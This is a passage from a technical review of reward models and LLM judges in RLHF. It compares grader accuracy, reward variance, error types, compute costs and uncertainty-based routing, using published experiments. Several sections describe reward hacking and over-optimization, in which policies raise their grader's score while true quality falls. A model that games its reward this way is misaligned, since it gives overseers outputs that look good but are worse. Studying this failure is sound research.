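| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate grader trained the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference is entirely above zero. The intervals cover only random error in the comparisons, because each setting was run once.

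The same thing happened within the training of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Over-optimization was part of the difference. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Across the eight settings, policies trained with judges that reasoned first lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct-answer judges.

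The gold ratings are a doubtful measure of good writing. At the peak of one run with a direct-answer judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge also answers directly, so it may favor policies trained by judges of the same kind. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the story from the direct-answer runs in 42 of them, which is close to chance.

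The team also trained the direct-answer judges to imitate the correct verdicts but trained the others with reinforcement learning, so the reasoning may not be why the others were worse graders. This comparison has no direct counterpart for Bradley-Terry reward models. The finding that larger judges trained better policies is more likely to carry over, but nobody has repeated the experiment with scalar reward models and UltraFeedback's more varied prompts.

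## Why ranking accuracy does not determine a grader's value

Suppose a policy gives three answers to the vitamin D question and two reward models score them. Both put the answers in the same order, but one of them squeezes its scores to a tenth of the other's. (The scores are invented.)

| Response | Wide score | Advantage | Squeezed score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning, with a meal | 1.8 | +1.3 | 0.18 | +0.13 |
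| At any time of day | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| Ask a doctor | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The two models have the same ranking accuracy, and best-of-three returns the same answer with either. In a plain policy gradient, however, the squeezed scores make the updates one-tenth as large. A KL penalty with the same coefficient also has ten times as much weight relative to the reward.

The original version of GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation (1.10 for the wide scores and 0.11 for the squeezed ones). Both sets of advantages become +1.18, +0.09 and −1.27. A developer could also multiply the squeezed scores by ten. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients, so it cancels much of a uniform squeeze anyway.

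Score compression is harder to fix when it varies across prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, multiplying every score by the same number doesn't increase the second group's share of the training signal. GRPO helps because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, but this also magnifies noise. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 would become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, even if the differences between them were only noise.

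### Low reward variance means slow improvement

*Reward variance* measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the responses a given policy produces to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If the policy is equally likely to produce each of the three answers above, the variance is 1.22 for the wide scores and 0.0122 for the squeezed ones. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because responses that the policy never produces don't contribute to it.

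Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance makes policy gradient training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

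where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The bound holds whether $t_\gamma$ refers to the reward model's own score or to true quality. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so a tenfold squeeze raises the minimum time tenfold.

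The proof starts from the policy gradient, which weights each response by its advantage. If all the likely responses score close to the mean, the gradient is small. The KL penalty doesn't help, because its gradient is zero at the start. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, but the proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. This keeps the policy near its starting point for a long time.

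They also prove that, for any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses. The inaccurate reward model gives one very good response a score of 1 and the other 999 scores near zero, in reverse order of quality. It ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. But the policy soon learns to produce the high-scoring response, provided it already does so occasionally.

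By the same theorem, fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the result doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow. It assumes exact gradients and the simplified kind of policy, so the experiments are better evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

### Five reward models trained on UltraFeedback

Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 80% of about 41,000 prompts from binarized UltraFeedback and kept the rest for policy training. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and replaced GPT-4's labels with ArmoRM's, so the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but not its original preferences. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that they had first fine-tuned on 10,000 AlpacaFarm examples.

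Five of the graders were Bradley-Terry reward models trained on different mixes of response pairs. The first was trained only on pairs of the policy's responses. The other four used the policy's responses on 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and UltraFeedback's own responses on the rest. A sixth grader was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes nearly all the variance in scores on those prompts. In the table, on-policy accuracy covers pairs of the policy's responses, and off-policy accuracy covers UltraFeedback's pairs.

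| Grader | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% (UltraFeedback's responses only) | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The variances are comparable because the team first rescaled each grader's scores to a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that 63% of the spread in scores is between responses to the same prompt. The other 37% is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it. For ArmoRM, about three quarters of the spread is between prompts.

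The team then trained the policy against each grader with RLOO. The squeezed gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate graders did. For the first couple of epochs, the policy's gold reward rose faster when it was trained with one of the fitted reward models than with the ordinary gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell.

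After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in gold reward at 0.83. The correlation was −0.51 for off-policy accuracy and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They appear to rest on only six graders, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. One of the six, the squeezed gold reward, was built to combine perfect accuracy with very low variance, and it lowers the correlations for accuracy. Among the five fitted models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost exactly, so their results can't show which of the two helped the policy.

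The team repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The table gives correlations after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and grader's own score | Variance and gold | On-policy accuracy and gold | Off-policy accuracy and gold | Variance plus accuracy and gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
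| Pythia-1B, different score scaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance consistently predicts how fast the grader's own score rises. Its correlation with gold reward is much weaker in the repeats, between 0.26 and 0.41, because a rise in the grader's score only helps if the grader is right. Combining variance with accuracy works better in every row, though only barely in the last, where the policy had learned from UltraFeedback's preferred responses and so its own responses resembled the dataset's. All five fitted models had similar variances in that row, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could explain little.

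Off-policy accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on the policy's own responses. The reward model fitted only to UltraFeedback's responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's pairs and the least accurate on the policy's own. Replacing a quarter of its training pairs with on-policy ones raised its variance from 0.314 to 0.438 and its on-policy accuracy by three points, and lowered its off-policy accuracy by less than one point. A developer who tests a grader only on held-out UltraFeedback pairs wouldn't see the benefit.

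It isn't clear how else to raise the variance. When Razin and colleagues scaled up the rewards, the pattern didn't change. They suggest that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the gradient estimated from samples, and scaling amplifies the noise too. They also propose encouraging larger margins when fitting the reward model, but didn't test this.

### The best grader depends on the policy

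A reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. If it distinguishes excellent answers from good ones but gives all bad answers about the same score, it provides a useful signal to a strong policy but almost none to a policy that produces only bad answers.

Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models. Ivison and colleagues trained one of them, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, on UltraFeedback. The table shows the gain in gold reward with RLOO (first) and GRPO (second) for three policies with about a billion parameters each. The first two policies had only supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, while the third is Meta's finished chat model.

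| Grader | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 / 0.067 | 0.278 / 0.281 | 0.124 / 0.159 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.280 / 0.290 | 0.105 / 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 / 0.101 | 0.320 / 0.274 | 0.097 / 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 / 0.080 | 0.274 / 0.279 | 0.101 / 0.140 |

With RLOO, a different grader was best for each policy. The UltraFeedback grader was the best for Llama 3.2 1B but the worst for its Instruct version. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and the reward it assigned rose the most, but it was the least accurate grader and the policies trained with it gained relatively little gold reward. So neither high variance nor high accuracy is a reliable guide on its own.

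The variances were also lower for the Instruct policy (0.26 to 0.34) than for the other two (0.41 to 0.64). A finished chat model's answers to a prompt probably differ less in quality, so any grader has smaller differences to score.

The best grader again varied with GRPO, but for Llama 3.2 1B the four graders performed too similarly to rank. These runs don't show whether GRPO would help a squeezed grader, because the team didn't include one. The RLOO runs used two responses per prompt. If the GRPO runs did too, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn every pair of advantages into +1 and −1, and only the order of the two scores would count.

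### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead sort a grader's errors by their effect on training. In the simplified policy they analyze, each response has an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Under a policy gradient, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

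$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains ground if it scores above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

One of their simulations has five responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table shows the first update with correct rewards, and then with an error that gives the mediocre response a reward of −1.

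| Response | Probability | Correct reward | Change in logit | Reward with the error | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces it ten times as often. The best response's probability falls at first. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and takes a long time to leave it, because it rarely samples anything better. An error like this is *beneficial* because, with it, only the best response gains probability and the policy moves straight to that response.

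*Benign* errors have almost no effect. If the grader gives a bad response −0.5 instead of −1, the response still scores below average and loses probability. An error also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the response. This second kind of error is safe only for a limited amount of training, because the theorem requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer the run lasts.

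Harmful errors come in two forms. If a bad response scores 1.5, the policy learns to produce it, which is ordinary reward hacking. If a bad but common response scores 0.8, the policy can keep producing it for a while, even though the best response still scores higher.

This example also shows that higher initial reward variance doesn't always mean faster training. The variance starts at 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the error. But with the correct rewards, it collapses once the policy produces little except the mediocre response, so they don't train the policy faster.

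Beneficial errors may be less common in language models than in this simulation, where changing one response's logit doesn't affect the others. In a real network, an update that makes a mediocre answer more likely often makes similar, better answers more likely too. Shang and colleagues show that when the best and mediocre responses are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one doesn't necessarily slow training and may even be necessary.

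The same kind of stalling occurred in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts with two added formatting rules. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. A reward for obeying both rules taught the policy both in only about half of the runs. In the others, it learned neither.

### A measure that ignores harmless errors

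The same analysis suggests a better way to count errors. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_r)\;<\;\max\big\{\,r(x,y_c),\;\bar r(x)\,\big\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If the policy's own responses average 0.9, harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will push the policy away from both responses. The extra cost is small: the team estimated the average from ten responses to each of 500 prompts.

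They tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each policy on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, three times per grader, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative.

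The individual results show that a grader's accuracy is only loosely related to the gains it produces. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 graders, 77.8%, and the lowest RewardBench 2 score, 30.6, but it produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies. InternLM2-1.8B was a more extreme case, with an accuracy of 82.8%, higher than that of seven other graders.

| Policy | Gain with InternLM2-1.8B | Range for the other 12 graders |
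|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

The same grader produced the best OLMo policy and badly degraded two others. A GPT model preferred the trained Llama 3.2 1B policy to its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons. Neither kind of accuracy predicted this failure. The table also shows that the other 12 graders produced fairly similar policies, and noise can easily distort a correlation based on such small differences.

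### Where accuracy does predict results

Accuracy is decisive for best-of-n. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n candidates, so no other grader can do better. Malik and colleagues found that among imperfect graders, too, the more accurate ones tend to pick better responses. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, covering math, code, factual questions and instruction-following, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

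The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models as graders in PPO training. The starting policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The graders with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, so the benchmark was roughly predictive at the low end. But graders scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

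Some of the highest-scoring graders did much worse than that. The policy improved far less when the grader came from a different line of models, for example one built on Llama Instruct. It also improved less when the grader's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model and data rather than use the published model.

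The length of training matters too. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with an accurate grader had usually moved less from its starting point when it reached a given gold reward. Accurate graders are also less prone to reward hacking. These advantages show mainly in long runs, and most of the evidence against judging graders by accuracy comes from short ones. The correlations with variance, for example, describe a policy that had seen only half of its training prompts. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with grader size. Larger graders made little difference early in reinforcement learning but delayed the decline in gold reward.

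These findings can be reconciled. Low accuracy rules out a grader, and accuracy determines how well best-of-n works. But among decent graders in a short policy gradient run, accuracy differs little, and reward variance and the match between grader and policy can matter more. This fits the earlier results on grader size, where Ivison and colleagues trained policies that performed almost equally well using graders 12.6 points apart on RewardBench. Raychev and colleagues got better policies from less accurate judges, but those judges didn't output scores, so reward variance can't directly explain that result.

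### What changes with a different gold reward

In most of these experiments, accuracy means agreement with ArmoRM and quality means ArmoRM's score. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2. Five of the 13 graders that Shang and colleagues tested score higher, and the best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1. But by ArmoRM's labels, it was only the eleventh most accurate of the 13. The Skywork model may often be right where it disagrees with ArmoRM, but every disagreement counts as an error, and what the policy learns from these disagreements doesn't raise its measured quality.

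Shang and colleagues repeated the test on one policy, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with that Skywork model as the gold reward and ArmoRM among the graders. They report that harm-aware accuracy again predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did. But the results they list imply that both measures predicted the gains far better than in the earlier test.

| Gold reward | Rank correlation, ordinary accuracy | Rank correlation, harm-aware accuracy |
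|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The order of the graders changed as well. RM-Gemma-2B fell from third place to twelfth, and the five remaining Skywork-V2 models took the top five places. This comparison is also biased, because those five were trained on the same data as the new gold reward and so naturally agree with it. Among the other eight graders, the correlation with ordinary accuracy is about 0.5. The gains also varied much more between repeated runs, typically by about 0.1, so the exact order is uncertain.

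The claim that accuracy hardly predicts policy quality therefore depends a good deal on ArmoRM. The theorems don't depend on it, since they hold for any true reward. The collapse with InternLM2-1.8B doesn't either, because it appeared in evaluations by ArmoRM, the Skywork model and the GPT judge.

The GPT judge's results also give some support to the original finding. Shang and colleagues had the judge compare each trained policy with its starting version on 500 prompts. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the grader with the highest accuracy by ArmoRM's labels (86.4%) produced the policy with the lowest win rate (64.6%), while the least accurate grader, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the policy with the highest (76.9%). But each win rate comes from a single run, and a GPT judge has its own biases.

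## What grading costs and when a stronger grader is worth paying for

Scoring a large set of responses once is cheap, even with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Cost becomes a problem when the grader generates its verdicts as text, when training has to wait for its scores, or when it has to run on every answer a user gets.

### The cost of a scalar score

A scalar reward model processes the prompt and response in one pass. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

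$$\text{operations}\approx 2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add very little for texts of a few hundred tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 7.8 trillion operations to score a prompt and response totaling 490 tokens.

Suppose a developer samples five responses to each of 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, at 490 tokens each. That is about 149 million tokens to score. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. The table's figures are based on an assumed sustained rate of 40% of this peak and an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

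| Grader | Operations | GPU time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes | $0.40 |
| 8B | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 hours | $5 |
| 70B | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 14.5 hours | $44 |

Poor batching could easily cut the rate to 10% of the peak and quadruple these figures. Even then, the 70B grader would cost less than $200. Memory may be a bigger obstacle than price, because the weights of a 70B model take about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and don't fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

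Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with two for grading, because training also computes gradients. One pass of DPO over 61,000 pairs with an 8B policy, including the reference model, needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Grading with an 8B model adds about 60% to that total, and grading with a 70B model adds more than five times the total.

### Generating the responses usually takes longer

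An 8B policy needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations to write the same responses, slightly fewer than an 8B grader needs to score them, because the policy can process each prompt once for all five responses. But writing usually takes much longer than scoring, since a language model writes one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. For an 8B model on an H100, each read takes about 5 milliseconds, so writing a 305-token response takes at least 1.5 seconds. Scoring it takes about 0.02 seconds.

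Generating many responses at once narrows the gap between generation and grading time, because each read of the weights then serves all of them, but the gap can still be wide. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each question for ten combinations of a test and a model. Generation took 560 hours on one A100, an older GPU. Scoring the solutions with an 8B reward model took 5.5 hours, about 1% of the generation time. That percentage ranged from 0.6% to 8% across the ten combinations. The solutions included long chains of reasoning, which take longer to generate, and faster generation software would raise the grader's share.

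### A 3B scorer against an 8B one

Gu and colleagues also scored the solutions with a smaller model from the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2. Their system takes a weighted vote over the final answers of the 16 solutions, in which solutions with higher rewards count for more. It answers only if the winning answer's share of the vote is large enough. They set the threshold so that the system would give a wrong answer to at most about 10% of questions. The table shows averages over the ten combinations.

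| Scorer | Accuracy when it answers | Questions answered | Total scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | 82.4% | 53.6% | |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4% | 60.5% | 2 h 35 min |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 61.5% | 5 h 30 min |

The reward scores let the system answer more questions at the same accuracy, and the 3B model provided nearly all of that benefit. Scoring with it was 1.9 to 2.3 times faster, depending on the combination. Gu and colleagues recommend a small scorer when compute is limited. But in their own setup it saved three hours out of more than 560, so there was little reason to choose the small model for its speed.

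The result may also not carry over to other uses. The two models are over nine points apart on RewardBench 2, but the vote probably hides much of that difference, because 16 solutions already contain a lot of information about the right answer. Best-of-n and policy training rely on the grader's scores alone. Unlike most UltraFeedback prompts, the questions also had short answers that the system could count as votes.

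### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge takes more compute and time than a scalar model of the same size because it generates text. Suppose an 8B judge reads a prompt and two responses totaling about 800 tokens, then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. That takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations, less than twice as many as scoring both responses with the scalar model. The difference in time is much larger because the judge generates its 1,000 tokens one after another.

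Judges that compare pairs also need more calls. To find the best and worst of five responses, a scalar model needs five calls, while a pairwise judge needs up to six comparisons. Judges often favor a response because of its position, so developers commonly run each comparison in both orders, as Raychev and colleagues did, which brings the total to up to twelve calls. For 61,000 prompts, the judge's 732,000 calls would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, the same as a 70B scalar grader.

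Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, measured the time per test item on two H100s. Their own judges, called BR-RM, reason in two rounds. They first pick the few criteria that matter most for the item and note possible problems, then check the responses for those problems and decide. Accuracy is the average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Grader | Type | Seconds per item | Accuracy |
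|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 0.015 | 73.9 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Reasoning, one round | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning, one round | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| BR-RM, 8B | Reasoning, two rounds | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM, 14B | Reasoning, two rounds | 15.9 | 84.2 |

(For InternLM2, the timing comparison lists an accuracy of 72.3, but its scores on the three tests average 73.9.)

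The 8B judge took over 600 times as long as the 7B scalar model and was almost nine points more accurate. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, since the 7B RM-R1 also reasons, took 5.1 seconds, and was no more accurate than the scalar model.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models reach a ceiling at 78.8, but they compared their judges only with older scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, released a few months earlier, scores 96.4 on RewardBench and 92.8 on RM-Bench, while the 8B BR-RM scores 91.0 and 85.0. A developer can therefore get a larger improvement on these two tests from a scalar model with better training data than from BR-RM, at almost no extra cost per call.

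**Latency and GPU time.** A judge's latency on a single item greatly overstates the GPU time it needs per item in bulk. At 9.5 seconds each, 732,000 calls run one at a time would take about 3,900 GPU-hours. The operation count implies only about 15 GPU-hours if the GPUs were as busy as in scalar scoring. A server that handles hundreds of comparisons at once would need somewhere between these two amounts, because each read of the weights produces a token for every comparison in the batch. For the 7B scalar model, the two estimates are close, at 2.5 GPU-hours from the measured time and 1.5 from the operation count.

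Grading time also depends on how much the judge writes. In Gu and colleagues' project, a 26B judge took 8.2 hours to score all the solutions, only 1.5 times as long as the 8B reward model took.

Latency matters in online training, where each update waits for the scores. Extra GPUs can't make one verdict much faster, because the judge generates its tokens one at a time. Over 1,000 updates, a 9.5-second judge would add at least 2.6 hours of waiting. Jiao and colleagues point out that asynchronous training avoids most of the wait, because the policy keeps training on earlier responses while the judge grades new ones. This doesn't reduce the judge's computation. It also means the policy trains on slightly out-of-date responses, but this may do little harm, since Lanchantin and colleagues got good results when they updated the model that generated responses only every ten steps.

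*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), suggests using a small grader, or a cheap one backed by a more expensive one, when there are many responses to score.

### Sending only uncertain pairs to a judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use an 8B reward model for most comparisons and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for those that appear unlike the reward model's training data.

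Their reward model reads both responses together and outputs the difference in reward. They chose this design because Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so uncertainty is easier to define for the difference.

The method distinguishes two reasons for doubt. Two responses may be about equally good, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case it can. Only the second kind sends a pair to the judge. The reward model turns each pair into a vector of numbers, $\phi$, and computes

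$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p=\frac{g}{u}$$

Here $g$ is the raw prediction of the reward difference, $p$ is the final one, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $\Sigma$, computed in one extra pass over the training data, is small in directions where training pairs were plentiful and large where they were rare. For a pair similar to many training pairs, $u$ is close to 1 and the prediction hardly changes. If the product under the root is 0.96, $u$ is 1.4, and a raw difference of 1.0 shrinks to 0.71. The calculation needs only one model, whereas an ensemble needs several. Reward models with and without the uncertainty estimate were about equally accurate.

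When $u$ exceeds a threshold, R1 labels the first response better, the second better, or the two tied. A win becomes a large fixed reward difference, whether the preference is slight or strong, and a tie becomes a difference of zero.

Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to R1.

| Test | Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Seconds, uncertain | Seconds, random |
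|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 | 208 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |

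On RewardBench, having R1 judge 42.5% of the pairs gave most of the benefit of having it judge all of them. But R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, which were probably harder, so the uncertainty rule's advantage over random choice was smaller when both had the same amount of time. In about 540 seconds, the uncertainty rule reached 90.6 and random choice reached 89.1, a difference of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the same number of calls. These times are a rough measure of computation because they also depend on the remote service that ran R1, which accepted at most 200 requests per minute.

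The gains were smaller in policy training, which used RLOO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. RLOO uses only the differences between responses, so the verdicts can be used directly in the advantages.

| Training | Calls to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Reward model only | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 7,668 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
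| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 10,522 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 21,363 | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| Random pairs to R1 | 7,523 | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Random pairs to R1 | 10,854 | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| Random pairs to R1 | 20,474 | 28.5 | 26.0 |

The uncertainty rule did better than random choice on both tests at every budget. But more than 21,000 calls to R1 raised scores by only 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and about one point on AlpacaEval 2 over the reward model alone. Random calls sometimes gave worse results than no calls, which suggests that chance can move these scores by a point or two. The team didn't train a policy on R1's verdicts for every pair, so it is unclear how much a perfect choice of pairs could have gained.

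Developers can also use uncertainty without paying for a judge. *RewardUQ* lists methods that lower a response's reward when that reward is uncertain, or leave the response out of training.

### Weighting cheap labels by confidence

Another way to save money is to label everything with a very small model and give the doubtful labels less weight. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the annotators are Bradley-Terry reward models with 125 million or 500 million parameters. Each trains on 30% of a preference dataset with its original labels, then labels the other 70%. A larger policy learns from those new labels, with the loss on each pair multiplied by

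$$C=2\,\big(\sigma(r_c-r_r)-0.5\big)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the annotator's scores for the response it prefers and the other one. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so the clear case counts about nine times as much.

The experiments measure how often a separate reward model scores the trained policy's response above the supervised starting model's. The table gives results on binarized UltraFeedback. IPO and rDPO are variants of DPO. The unweighted labels come from an earlier method that trains the annotator with DPO instead.

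| Annotator and policy | Method | GPT-4's labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125M and 13B | DPO | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| | IPO | 63.4 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| | rDPO | 58.9 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 14B | DPO | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| | IPO | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| | rDPO | 72.4 | 75.1 | 76.8 |

The weighted labels did better than GPT-4's in all six settings, by three points on average. The tiny model improved on the GPT-4 labels it was trained on, probably because the weighting nearly removes the dataset's many near-ties. This fits the earlier finding that DPO learns more from pairs with a large gap in quality.

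The two columns of weak labels don't isolate the effect of weighting, because their annotators also differ. A cleaner test used HH-RLHF and the same kind of annotator throughout. The table shows averages over its harmlessness data, helpfulness data and the two combined.

| Labels used | OPT, 125M and 1.3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| All weak labels, unweighted | 66.7 | 60.8 |
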